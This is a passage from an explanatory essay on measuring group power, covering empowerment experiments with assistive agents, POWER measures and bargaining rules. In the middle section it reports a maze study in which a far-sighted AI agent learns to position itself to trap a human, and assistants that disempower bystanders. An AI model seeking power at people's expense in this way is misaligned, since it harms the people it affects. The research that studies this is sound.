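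The percentages measure how often the bystander lost, but not how much, since even a tiny loss counts under the study's definition. They also depend on the program that generated the layouts, which placed some boxes next to the user and kept the rest off the bystander's path. As a result, the user tended to need help and the bystander tended to have something to lose.

### Maximising the sum

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which also maximises their average. They used 110 layouts in which an agent had to pick up a key before it could enter its goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

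Switching from an assistant that served only the user to one that used the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change it significantly in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander collected significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

Whether the user lost by sharing an assistant depends on the comparison. In one layout that the study describes in detail, the user did worse with a shared assistant than with a private one, but both the user and the bystander did much better than with an assistant that acted at random.

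Yang and colleagues give the two parties equal weight but note that there is no "ground truth" about whom to prioritise. Both parties' empowerment is measured in bits, so the sum has a common unit, but an extra bit might be very useful to one person and useless to another.

### Influence compared with attainable utility

A person's empowerment can fall while their attainable utility stays as high as possible. Suppose a bystander wants only to stay where it is. If the assistant freezes it there, the bystander's actions no longer make any difference, but its goal is perfectly satisfied. Conversely, a bystander that can walk to every cell except the one it wants has a lot of influence over where it ends up but can't achieve its goal.

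Heitzig and Potham criticise empowerment because it has no clear meaning in terms of people's ability to attain goals. They prove a connection in one simple case, where a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and each possible goal is a single outcome. If we add up the person's chances of attaining each goal and take the logarithm to base 2, the result is at least as large as their empowerment. For example, suppose each of two levers produces its own outcome with probability 3/4 and the other lever's outcome with probability 1/4. The chances add up to 1.5, which gives 0.58 bits, while empowerment is only 0.19 bits. But this limit applies to the total over all the goals, so we can't use it to work out how well a member could achieve their one goal.

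The gridworld study also measures the bystander's influence given what the assistant will do, whereas attainable utility would assume that the assistant does everything it can for the bystander. The bystander in the corner has little empowerment because the assistant never moves the box. But if the user and the bystander controlled the assistant together, the bystander's attainable utility would still be high, because the assistant could move the box at any time.

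Most of the losses in the study are therefore like the woodland sibling's loss when the others vote to plant apple trees everywhere, even though the farm could still have been a wood. When an assistant pushes a box into a corner and can't pull it out, the loss is more like offer B, because the group can never again do something it could have done for one of its members.

### Competition without conflicting goals

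Other experiments also measure power by goals, as POWER does, but with two agents instead of one. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but noted that nobody yet formally understood if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) looked for this effect in a small maze.

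The maze has 31 open cells and two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Each agent gets a random reward between 0 and 1 for every possible pair of positions, drawn independently of the other agent's rewards. The human first learns the best policy for its rewards while the AI moves at random. The AI then learns the best response to that policy, and the human can't adapt. Each agent's POWER at a pair of positions is its average future reward from there, over many random draws of both agents' rewards.

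Harris and simonsdsuo found a negative correlation between the two agents' POWERs in all four versions of the maze they describe. The correlation would be about zero if the positions useful to one agent were unrelated to those useful to the other.

| | Discount factor 0.1 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can occupy the same cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't occupy the same cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

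The human had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI was at a dead end. With short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction.

When the agents couldn't share a cell, short-sighted ones competed slightly less, because adjacent agents got in each other's way and both did badly. Far-sighted agents competed more. The AI had the most POWER, and the human unusually little, when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps away from being able to block the exit. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of this blocking strategy appeared quite suddenly at some discount factor above 0.9.

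Agents compete even when they can pass through each other, because their rewards depend on both positions. If the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards, so an AI with more choices can more easily pull the pair towards positions that suit itself. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could share cells, neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be zero. The agents' goals are unrelated only in the statistical sense, since the agents still make conflicting demands on the same pair of positions, much as the siblings do on the same farm.

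Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation, but it includes a clear way for one agent to gain at another's expense. When the AI moves to a cell from which it can trap the human, which is a kind of acquisition, the AI's POWER rises and the human's falls. We can't tell from the correlations whether the average of the two rises, since that depends on the sizes of the changes.

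The human's POWER in the maze also differs from a coalition member's attainable utility, because the AI pursues its own rewards instead of helping. Tarsney gives an example of power without competition, in which friends ordering pizza would each defer to whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

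We assume this kind of deference whenever we calculate an entry in a coalition's vector. To test whether an acquisition lowers an entry, an experimenter would therefore have to train both agents to serve one member's goal, once with the acquisition and once without it, and repeat this for every member.

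## Can all the members' attainable utilities be reached together?

Usually they can't, because each entry assumes that the whole coalition serves one member. The siblings would need twelve hectares to reach (4, 4, 4) together, and they have only four.

Economists who study bargaining use a similar list of the highest utility each person could get, taken separately. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, calls it the "aspiration point", and Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, calls it the "ideal point". Both leave out agreements that would make someone worse off than having no agreement. If the siblings would all get nothing without an agreement, this restriction excludes no agreements, and their ideal point is the attainable-utility vector.

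Some coalitions can reach their ideal point. If one sibling only wants the barn roof mended, another only wants the well cleaned, and they have enough money for both jobs, each can have their best result. The pairs of utilities they can reach form a rectangle, with the ideal point at its top right corner. Rachmilevitch calls such cases "rectangular situations" and notes that nobody needs a theory of bargaining to solve them.

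### One choice for every goal

Sen's ordering of option sets is stricter than Foster's. It ranks set A at least as high as set B only if A contains a single option that is at least as good as every option in B under every preference.

Foster's ordering ranks Kamala's choice between the dance film and the fight film, with its vector of (5, 3), above the mixed film, with (0, 0). Sen's ordering leaves them unranked, because neither the dance film nor the fight film gives both the 5 and the 3. Foster points out that Sen's ordering may not even rank a set at least as high as itself. This happens with the set of the dance and fight films, since neither is at least as good as the other in both moods.

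Sen justifies the stricter ordering by the timing of the choice. Foster's ordering is the natural one if Kamala learns her mood before she picks a film. But if she must buy a ticket for a particular film before she knows her mood, she can't plan on getting 5 in one mood and 3 in the other. Each film then gives her a fixed pair of results, and Sen's ordering compares those pairs.

Coalition members are in much the same position as Kamala when she buys her ticket early. For example, two friends might go to the cinema, one who always wants dancing and one who always wants fighting. They know what they want, but they have to watch the same film, so the pairs of results open to them are (5, −5), (0, 0) and (−3, 3). Both friends' tastes count, and nothing they learn later will change that.

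This means that an option can be useful to a coalition without raising any entry in its vector. In an example of Sen's that Foster recounts, a cautious person judges each film by its worst result. Given only the dance and fight films, this person picks the fight film and risks −3. If the mixed film is also showing, they pick that and are sure of 0. The vector is (5, 3) in both cases. (Friends who care only about expected utility could manage without the mixed film. If they pick the dance film with probability 3/8 and the fight film otherwise, each of them expects 0.)

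An acquisition passes Sen's test if accepting it would let the coalition give all its members, at the same time, what each could have had alone after declining it. The siblings would need twelve hectares to pass. If a neighbour gave them seven hectares suitable for any use, their vector would rise from (4, 4, 4) to (11, 11, 11), but they would still be one hectare short. Seven extra hectares could help all three, so the test is too strict to be a general definition of gaining power. Passing it is still a strong result, because the siblings could then stop competing for what each could previously get only by taking over the whole farm.

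### What one policy can achieve

A list of results, one for each member, is *jointly attainable* if a single policy gives every member their result. On the farm, (2, 1, 1) is jointly attainable, and so is any other list of non-negative numbers with a sum of at most 4. A policy can involve chance. If the siblings draw lots for the whole farm, each gets 4/3 hectares on average.

The *Pareto frontier* consists of the jointly attainable lists that the coalition can't improve for one member without making another worse off. The farm's frontier contains every list that adds up to exactly 4, so the vector (4, 4, 4), which adds up to 12, lies far beyond it.

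The average of the attainable utilities is therefore usually higher than any average the members can achieve together. In symbols,

max [V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π)]/*n* ≤ (AU₁ + … + AUₙ)/*n*,

where the maximum runs over every policy π. To prove this, we take any policy and compare it with the vector. It gives each member at most that member's attainable utility, so its average can't exceed the average of the vector. The two sides are equal only if one policy is best for every member.

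Good's proof about free evidence uses the same inequality, with test results in place of members. But a coalition can't choose a different act for each member, as it can for each test result, so it can normally attain only the smaller side of the inequality.

For the siblings' offers, the best average under one policy is simply the total area they can use, divided by three.

| Offer | Average of the separate bests | Best average under one policy |
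|---|---|---|
| Decline | 4 | 1.33 |
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6.67 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 10 |

The two averages rank offers B and C differently. Offer C has the higher average of separate bests because each of its five new hectares counts twice, once as possible orchard and once as possible pasture. Offer B brings eight new hectares, but seven of them suit only fruit. When each hectare can have only one use, the extra land gives offer B the higher average.

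### What the members would agree on

The siblings can reach the best average in many ways, some of which leave one of them with nothing. To predict what each will get, we need to know how they divide the land. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derives an answer for two people twice, once from axioms about the properties a solution should have and once from a model of the negotiation.

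The *Nash bargaining solution* depends on which results are jointly attainable and on the *disagreement point*, which lists what the members get if they fail to agree. Any member can bring about disagreement by refusing an offer. If *d*ᵢ is what member *i* gets in that case and *x*ᵢ is what they get from an agreement, the solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × … × (xₙ − dₙ).

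This has the same maximum as the geometric average of the gains.

Kıbrıs sets out Nash's proof that only this rule meets four conditions. It always picks an agreement on the Pareto frontier. It gives members equal utility when the problem is the same from each one's point of view. Its choice doesn't depend on the units or zero points of the members' utility scales. And it still picks the same agreement if some of the other options are removed.

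For two members, the proof starts by rescaling their utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). If the members can choose at random between agreements, every available result then lies on or below the line where the two utilities add up to 2. If every result on or below that line were available, the problem would be the same for both members, so a rule that meets the conditions would have to pick (1, 1). Removing the results that aren't available leaves (1, 1) in place, so the rule must pick it in the original problem too.

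The condition about units avoids a problem with the arithmetic average. Multiplying the orchard sibling's utilities by ten makes the product for every agreement ten times as large, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

We can't work out the bargain from the vector alone. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating with a country that wants to join. They must agree on a tariff rate *t*, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on EU goods during accession. The EU's utility is 1 − *t*, the country's is *t*, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Their vector is (1, 1), and Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, so that its utility is √*t*, the vector is still (1, 1), but the product of the two utilities, (1 − *t*)√*t*, is largest when the tariff is 1/3. The EU gets a better deal although neither side's attainable utility has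 changed.

### Higher entries and worse bargains

An exchange can raise every member's attainable utility and still leave every member with less. Suppose a painter and a potter share a studio and will lose the lease if they can't agree on how to use the space. Having the whole studio is worth 3 to either of them and leaves the other with 0. They can also put up a partition, which gives them 2.5 each. Their landlord offers to exchange the studio for a larger one that they can't divide, and where clay dust would ruin any wet paint. The new studio would be worth 4 to whichever of them had it and 0 to the other.

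The exchange raises their vector from (3, 3) to (4, 4). In the old studio, Nash's rule gives them (2.5, 2.5), with a product of 6.25. In the new studio, their fairest option is to toss a coin for the lease, so each expects 2. The product is then only 4, so both should turn the exchange down.

Bargaining differently wouldn't help. Their results in the new studio can't add up to more than 4, so at least one of them must expect 2 or less.

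The exchange removes an old option, the partition, so it fails the test of inclusion. But a member can lose even if the coalition keeps every option it had. Suppose a baker and a florist share a shop with enough room for both to do everything they want, which gives them utilities of (1, 1). Without an agreement they would lose the shop and get (0, 0). They then acquire a large oven, which they are free to leave off. Running it would triple the baker's utility to 3, but the heat would spoil some flowers and reduce the florist's utility to 0.7. They could also close the bakery and use the oven to warm a greenhouse, which would give them (0, 1.1).

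The oven raises both entries, from (1, 1) to (3, 1.1). Under Nash's rule, the outcome is now (3, 0.7), because its product, 2.1, is higher than that of (1, 1) or any random mixture of the options. The florist could attain more than before but ends up with 0.7 instead of 1.

This depends on what happens if they disagree. If either of them could insist on leaving the oven off without losing the shop, the disagreement point would be (1, 1). Every plan that gives the baker more than 1 gives the florist less than 1, so the florist would refuse any such plan and still get 1.

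In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticised Nash's rule for allowing losses like the florist's. As Rachmilevitch describes their point, a player may lose from an expansion under Nash's rule even if it raises the most that player could get for every amount the other gets. Kalai and Smorodinsky's own rule gives each member the same fraction of their possible gain from the disagreement point to the ideal point, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the shop, the fraction is about 74%, so the baker gets 2.23 and the florist gets 0.82. The florist still loses because the baker's entry has risen so much. Under this rule, a member is guaranteed not to lose from an expansion only if the other members' entries stay the same.

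The *egalitarian rule* gives all members the largest equal gain possible. It would keep the baker and the florist at (1, 1), and it never makes anyone worse off when a coalition's options expand. But the outcome depends on the units. In the tariff example, doubling the EU's utilities moves the egalitarian tariff from 1/2 to 2/3, although the EU's preferences haven't changed.

Kıbrıs presents a theorem of Kalai's showing that we can't easily have both advantages. The egalitarian rule is the only one that never lets an expansion hurt anyone, treats members alike in symmetrical problems, doesn't depend on the zero points of their scales and never selects an agreement that everyone could strictly improve on. That rule depends on the units of the scales, so no rule with all these properties can be independent of the units. If we want to promise members that they will never lose from an expansion,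 we again have to compare one member's gains with another's.

The same difficulty arises when people divide ordinary goods. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* considers two people with equal rights to a stock of goods. Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, neither person loses when the stock of a single good grows, but someone can lose when there are two or more goods. *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988) proves that no method of division can always choose a Pareto-optimal result while also letting everyone benefit when the stock grows and leaving everyone at least as well off as an equal split would.

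### Lower entries and better bargains

A member can also get more from bargaining when their entry falls. The next table shows how many hectares the orchard, pasture and woodland siblings would get under two of these rules if none of them would get anything without an agreement. It omits offer D because no agreement under that offer could give the woodland sibling anything.

| Offer | Attainable utilities | Nash's rule | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
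|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | (4, 4, 4) | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) |
| A | (6, 5, 4) | (2, 2, 2) | (2.4, 2, 1.6) |
| B | (12, 5, 1) | (7, 4, 1) | (8, 3.33, 0.67) |
| C | (9, 9, 2) | (3.5, 3.5, 2) | (4.05, 4.05, 0.9) |

Offer C halves the woodland sibling's entry, but under Nash's rule this sibling's share rises from 1.33 hectares to 2. This is because the other two can put much of their orchard and pasture on the new land, so they need less of the old farm. Offer C gives every sibling at least as much as offer A does, although A is the only offer that lowers nobody's entry.

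Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each sibling's share is proportional to what that sibling could attain. Offer C lowers what the woodland sibling could attain, so that sibling's share would fall to 0.9 hectares. Whether the woodland sibling should oppose offer C therefore depends on how the three siblings expect to divide the land.

### Members who act separately

A bargain assumes the members can choose a policy together and carry it out. If they choose their actions separately, what each can achieve depends on what the others do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends POWER to this case.

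They begin with someone working on a team project. If the teammates carry out all of this person's orders, the person can get the best result possible, which is what attainable utility measures. If the teammates sabotage everything, the person gets the worst result. Teammates usually do neither, because they have goals of their own. The new definition therefore takes the others' strategies as given and asks how well one player could do in response. For a player with a fixed goal,

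POWERᵢ = max E[rᵢ(aᵢ, the others' actions)],

where the maximum runs over every action *a*ᵢ open to player *i*, and *r*ᵢ is that player's reward. If the goal is uncertain, we take the average of this maximum over the player's possible goals. Turner had first considered a definition closer to Weber's, based on what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that it wasn't quite right.

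In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, *c*. midco and TurnTrout prove that the players' POWERs then add up to at least *c*. The sum is exactly *c* only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Two siblings could play such a game by using rock, paper, scissors to decide who gets a hectare, and splitting it if they tie. If both always play rock, each gets half a hectare. But either could have won the whole hectare by playing paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose each move with equal probability. Any reply is then worth half a hectare on average, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1.

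If only one sibling switches from rock to random moves, that sibling's own POWER remains 1 because the other is still playing rock. The other's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2 because their opponent is no longer predictable. In a comment on the post, midco says that playing better doesn't change your own POWER but reduces your opponents'. The attainable-utility vector stays at (1, 1) throughout because it is calculated assuming that either sibling would lose on purpose if the other's goal required it.

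A player's best response is worth at least as much as their present strategy. Adding this up over all the players shows that total POWER is at least the total of their actual expected rewards, which is *c*. The two totals are equal only if every player is already playing a best response, which is what a Nash equilibrium means. The excess over *c* is the sum of what the players miss by not playing their best responses. When both siblings play rock, each misses half a hectare, so the excess is one hectare.

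One commenter, adamShimi, called the result underwhelming because it seemed to restate the obvious point that if you play a constant-sum game better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the theorem had not been obvious to him, since he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did, and he didn't believe the result when Stavrianos first suggested it. He also valued having a proof that used the same idea of power as the results about single agents. After rereading the post, adamShimi realised that he had missed the role of holding the other strategies fixed, and said he was a bit more excited about the definition.

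The objection is fair about the proof, which needs only one inequality. But the result was worth writing down because at least two people who knew the subject well had misunderstood what it implies about total POWER.

Daniel Kokotajlo worried that if total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, the measure seems to suggest that they would be better off playing badly. He proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading, because it would force a quantity that varies to stay constant. The siblings' game partly supports both views. Their total POWER is twice as high when they both play rock, but they get half a hectare each on average either way. The extra POWER is real in that either sibling could use it, but they can't both use it at once, so the total doesn't measure how well off they are.

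midco and TurnTrout conjecture that gaining POWER tends to come at other players' expense in many other games too, and that this depends on how far the players' goals conflict. They also suspect that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the total each could have in the best case. This can't be true for every set of strategies. Suppose two siblings want to have lunch together, which is worth 2 to both of them at the café by the river, 1 at the station café and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the station, neither can do better by going somewhere else alone, so each has a POWER of 1. Yet (2, 2) is jointly attainable, and they would reach it if they could only make a plan.

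A later copy of Stavrianos's write-up on Turner's website carries a warning about treating reward functions as goals. Turner now thinks this can seriously mislead people about how AI works, because rewards shape a system during training and aren't necessarily what it pursues. The theorem holds for any numbers used to score the outcomes, but to apply it to a trained system, we would have to find out what the system is trying to achieve.

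### What the vector can still settle

No bargain, vote or lottery can give a member more than their entry in the vector, so a member is certain to lose if an acquisition lowers their entry below what they would otherwise have received. If the siblings would otherwise share the farm equally, the woodland sibling would have 1.33 hectares. Offer B limits woodland to one hectare, so this sibling will lose at least a third of a hectare however the three divide the land. Offer C limits woodland to two hectares, so this sibling could gain.

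We can find these limits without knowing the disagreement point or how the members will bargain. This is useful when a coalition has to decide on an acquisition long before its members settle how to use it.

The entries also have a direct meaning if the members draw lots for control of everything. With *n* members and equal chances, each expects at least 1/*n* of their entry, provided nobody's utility can be negative. If the painter and the potter got on so badly that they would toss a coin for any studio they rented, each would expect 1.5 from the old one and 2 from the new one. Both would then be right to accept the exchange, which leaves them worse off only if they can share.

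## How does geometric averaging change the verdict on acquisition?

If the siblings go by the geometric average, they should decline offers B and D, even though both raise their plain average. They should still accept offer C, although it halves what the woodland sibling could attain. The plain average adds up the hectares each sibling gains or loses, while the geometric average depends on the proportion by which each entry changes, so a large gain for someone who already has a lot may not make up for a small loss to someone who has little.

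With equal weights, we multiply the *n* entries and take the *n*th root. The geometric average of 4 and 9 is √36 = 6, while their plain average is 6.5. If the members have different weights, w₁ to wₙ, which add up to 1, each weight becomes an exponent:

G(*x*) = x₁^(w₁) × … × xₙ^(wₙ).

In a firm, for example, the weights could be the partners' voting shares. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

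ln G(*x*) = w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₙ ln xₙ.

The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so both formulas rank vectors in the same order.

### The acceptance rule

Let rᵢ be member *i*'s attainable utility if the coalition accepts, divided by their attainable utility if it declines. The geometric average rises when

w₁ ln r₁ + … + wₙ ln rₙ > 0.

With equal weights, the geometric average rises when the ratios of members' new entries to their old ones multiply to more than 1. Doubling one member's entry exactly offsets halving another's. If an entry falls to a quarter, offsetting it requires another member's entry to quadruple or two others' entries to double.

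| Offer | Orchard, pasture, woodland | Ratios to declining | Product of ratios | Plain average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | (4, 4, 4) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A | (6, 5, 4) | 1.5, 1.25, 1 | 1.88 | 5 | 4.93 |
| B | (12, 5, 1) | 3, 1.25, 0.25 | 0.94 | 6 | 3.91 |
| C | (9, 9, 2) | 2.25, 2.25, 0.5 | 2.53 | 6.67 | 5.45 |
| D | (30, 30, 0) | 7.5, 7.5, 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Offer B narrowly fails. One more hectare of fruit land would raise the orchard entry to 13 and the product of the entries to 65, above the 64 for declining. Offer C passes comfortably, so the geometric average doesn't give each member a veto. If the orchard and pasture siblings have equal weights, offer C fails only when the woodland sibling has more than about 54% of the total weight, and offer B passes when that sibling has less than about 32%.

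The siblings all start at 4, so their plain and geometric averages both start at 4. A geometric average is never higher than the plain average of the same numbers, so any offer that raises the siblings' geometric average also raises their plain one. This isn't always true when members start with unequal entries. For example, a change from (1, 100) to (10, 90) raises the geometric average from 10 to 30 but lowers the plain average from 50.5 to 50.

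A geometric average works much better than a plain average for comparing proportions. If an offer takes two members from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), the plain average of their ratios is 1.25, an apparent 25% gain. If a later offer takes them back to (1, 1), the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the average is again 1.25. A coalition that judged offers by the plain average would accept both and end up where it started. The product of the ratios is 1 each time, so the geometric average correctly shows no gain.

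In the vineyard, where a delay multiplies everything by *d* and the merchant's harvest grows by a factor of *g*, the vector (*dg*, *d*) has a geometric average of *d*√*g*. The partners should therefore replant only if

*d*√*g* > 1.

With a four-year delay and a growth factor of 2.2, this comes to 0.97, so the geometric average falls even though the plain average rises. For the geometric average to rise, the growth factor would have to be more than 2.32, compared with 2.05 for the plain average.

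The gap between the two rules depends on who is in the majority. With one merchant and nine hosts, the merchant's harvest would have to grow about 68-fold to raise the geometric average and 6.2-fold to raise the plain average. With nine merchants and one host, the thresholds are 1.60 for the geometric average and 1.58 for the plain one, so the geometric average gives a heavily outnumbered host very little protection.

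### Garrabrant's case

In the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) gives that name to a group of techniques that tend to maximise geometric averages, including Nash's bargaining rule and Kelly betting. A Kelly bettor maximises the geometric average of their possible wealth. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even odds, a Kelly bettor bets a fifth of their wealth, while someone maximising expected wealth bets all of it.

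Garrabrant's argument for using the same average across people starts from a "veil of ignorance", where you choose for a group without knowing which member you will be. A utilitarian maximises the average of the members' expected utilities, weighted by the chance of being each person, while an egalitarian maximises the lowest expected utility.

The utilitarian and the egalitarian both need a way to put different people's utilities on a common scale. The utilitarian also needs the probabilities, and the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person. Garrabrant thinks we can make some progress on the probabilities and the zero points, but has no proposal for the scales. A geometric average needs only probabilities and zero points because, like Nash's rule, it doesn't depend on anyone's scale.

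The three rules would divide the time on a shared radio differently. In the textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin considers people who work in one room and each like a single station. Suppose there are ten of them, six who like jazz, three who like folk and one who likes the news, and each person's utility is the fraction of the day their station is on. Maximising the sum of utilities means playing jazz all day. The egalitarian rule gives each station a third of the day. Maximising the product gives jazz 60% of the day, folk 30% and the news 10%, in proportion to the number of fans.

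Garrabrant proves that we can always choose scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian would both accept the geometric answer. In the radio example, we divide each person's utility by what that answer gives them, which is 0.6 for a jazz fan, 0.3 for a folk fan and 0.1 for the news fan. Everyone then gets exactly 1 from the 60/30/10 split. A full day of jazz is worth 6/0.6 = 10 in total, as is a full day of either other station, so the utilitarian is indifferent between all timetables. The egalitarian strictly prefers the 60/30/10 split, because any other timetable would take somebody below 1.

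The general proof uses the fact that ln *x* has a slope of 1 at *x* = 1. When everyone's utility is 1, a small change therefore affects the sum of the logarithms and the sum of the utilities at the same rate. If some other policy had a higher sum of utilities, the group could raise the sum of the logarithms by choosing that policy with a small probability, which is impossible because the sum of the logarithms is already at its maximum. So no policy has a higher sum of utilities, and nobody can rise above 1 unless somebody else falls below it, which satisfies the egalitarian as well.

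We get the scales by working backwards from the geometric answer, so this is less of a reconciliation than it seems. A utilitarian with independent evidence that the news fan cared far more than anyone else would have no reason to accept those scales.

Moulin points out that ignoring scales does have a practical advantage. A folk fan can get more folk music by exaggerating how much they enjoy it if the group maximises the sum, or by understating it if the group helps whoever is worst off, but neither works if the group maximises the product.

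Changing the units doesn't change the siblings' verdicts either. Counting woodland in tenths of a hectare, which reversed the plain average's verdict on offer B, changes the vectors to (4, 4, 40) and (12, 5, 10). Their products are 640 and 600, so the ratio is still 0.94. Weights and units are therefore separate choices in a geometric average, unlike in a plain average.

In some situations, though, a proportional compromise is clearly wrong. Moulin replaces the radio stations with sinking boats, only one of which a rescuer can reach. If the boats hold six people, three people and one person, maximising the product of everyone's chances of rescue means heading for the fullest boat only 60% of the time. This saves 4.6 people on average instead of 6. Moulin thinks nobody would hesitate to go to the fullest boat every time.

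### Averaging before or after the members share

Garrabrant averages what each person would get from one shared decision. The siblings' geometric averages above combine their separate bests, which no single policy gives them all. We can also look for the one policy that maximises the geometric average of the members' joint results:

max G(V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)).

The geometric average of the siblings' utilities under any one policy can't be higher than the geometric average of their attainable utilities, because no policy gives a sibling more than the most they could attain. If every sibling would get 0 without an agreement, maximizing the geometric average selects the same policy as Nash's rule.

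| Offer | Geometric average of separate bests | Highest geometric average under one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 4 | 1.33 |
| A | 4.93 | 2 |
| B | 3.91 | 3.04 |
| C | 5.45 | 2.90 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Offer B is worse than declining in the middle column but the best choice in the last one. Under Nash's rule, the woodland sibling's share would fall only from 1.33 hectares to 1, while the other two shares would at least triple.

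The argument from behind the veil therefore supports the last column. It gives no direct reason to average attainable utilities geometrically, because people behind the veil care about what they will actually get.

The two columns do agree for coalitions that can't share. If the siblings draw lots for the whole farm and the losers get nothing, each expects a third of their entry, so the geometric average of their expectations is a third of the figure in the middle column. Offer B would lower this average from 1.33 to 1.30.

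### Where to put zero

A person's choices under risk determine neither the unit nor the zero point of their utility function. If we add 10 to all the woodland sibling's utilities, this sibling will make the same choices. But offer B then changes the vector from (4, 4, 14) to (12, 5, 11), and the product rises from 224 to 660, so the geometric average now clearly favours accepting.

A much smaller shift, adding a tenth of a hectare to the woodland sibling's utilities, also makes offer B pass, with a product of 66 compared with 65.6. The same shift gives offer D a product of 90, so the siblings should now accept an offer that removes all their woodland.

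The plain average has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the units of each person's utility but not on the zero points. Adding a constant to someone's utilities raises the average by the same amount whether the coalition accepts or declines, so the verdict stays the same. Moulin states that the sum is the only rule of its kind that doesn't depend on individual zero points, and that the product is the only one that doesn't depend on individual units. A coalition that wants a complete ranking from such a rule must therefore justify either its units or its zeros.

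Moulin's example of choosing where to put a public facility shows that two reasonable zeros for utility can give different answers. Suppose two people live on a street one kilometre long, one halfway along and the other at the end, and each wants a post office as close to home as possible. If each person's utility is 0 when the post office is a kilometre from their home, the product of their utilities is highest with the post office midway between their homes. If each person's utility is instead 0 when the post office is as far from their home as the street allows, the product is highest with it right next to the person in the middle.

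Hectares have a natural zero, and Garrabrant intends geometric averages mainly for natural quantities like land area. But having no woodland may not be the right zero for the woodland sibling, who might still enjoy living on the farm.

We could instead set each member's zero at what they would get if cooperation failed, as Nash does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates bargaining theory to machine learning, notes that designers have to specify this fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit. The fallback is also harder to specify for three members than for two. If the woodland sibling leaves, the other two might keep farming together or split up too, and the fallbacks would be different in each case.

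A third option is to set the zero at each member's attainable utility if the coalition declines. The rule then requires every member to gain. Offer A brings gains of 2, 1 and 0, so its product is 0, no better than declining. Offers B, C and D all give the woodland sibling a negative utility, which makes the product unreliable. For example, utilities of −2 and −3 have a product of 6, which would rank above utilities of 1 and 4, whose product is 4. We therefore have to exclude any option that takes someone below zero before we multiply.

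Garrabrant suggests setting the zero points at some default that the group could achieve, so that at least one option leaves nobody below zero. But he admits in the last essay of the series that the theory doesn't explain where zero points come from.

Members can take advantage of this gap. Moulin notes that when a group maximises the product, a member always gains by raising their own zero. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing £10 and each values money in proportion to the amount. Maximising the product gives them £5 each. If Ann convinces Bob that any share up to £4 is worthless to her, the product becomes (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), where *x* is Ann's share, and it is highest when she gets £7.

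A member can even gain a veto this way. If the woodland sibling persuades the others that two hectares of trees are as bad as none, offer C gives this sibling a utility of 0, and the geometric average is then 0 however much more land the orchard and pasture siblings get.

The formula gives a veto to any member whose utility would reach zero, however trivial their goal. This seems reasonable only when zero means something like starvation or the loss of the only thing the member cares about. If a member's entry is already 0, even the smallest improvement for them justifies almost any loss to the others. For example, a change from (0, 100, 100) to (0.001, 1, 1) raises the product from 0 to 0.001. If a member's goal is impossible whatever the coalition does, every option scores 0, so the average can't rank the options.

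### Before or after the coin lands

Each entry in the vector is an expected value, so we have been averaging over chance first and then over members. Switching the order can reverse the verdict. Suppose two members can either have (5, 5) for certain or toss a fair coin for (16, 1) or (1, 16). If we average over chance first, the toss gives each member 8.5, so the geometric average is 8.5 and they should toss. If we average over members first, the geometric average is √16 = 4 however the coin lands, so its expected value is also 4 and they should take the certain 5.

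Garrabrant takes expectations before taking the geometric average. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order. They train an agent that earns several kinds of reward, and maximise the expected geometric average of the long-run totals. They show that even approximating the maximum is computationally intractable, including in environments small enough to list every state in a table.

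The paper's learning algorithm lets the agent act differently in the same state at different times, which is useful because the fairest next step depends on who has already received what. If one member has collected 16 and the other 1, a further reward raises the geometric average more if it goes to the member with 1. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm did better than methods that maximise a weighted sum.

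The order doesn't matter in the siblings' lawsuit. Winning leads to (12, 8, 5), with a geometric average of 7.83, and losing ruins all three. With a 40% chance of losing, both methods give 0.6 × 7.83 = 4.70, because the risk shrinks everyone's expected result by the same proportion, whereas the coin toss helps one member at the other's expense.

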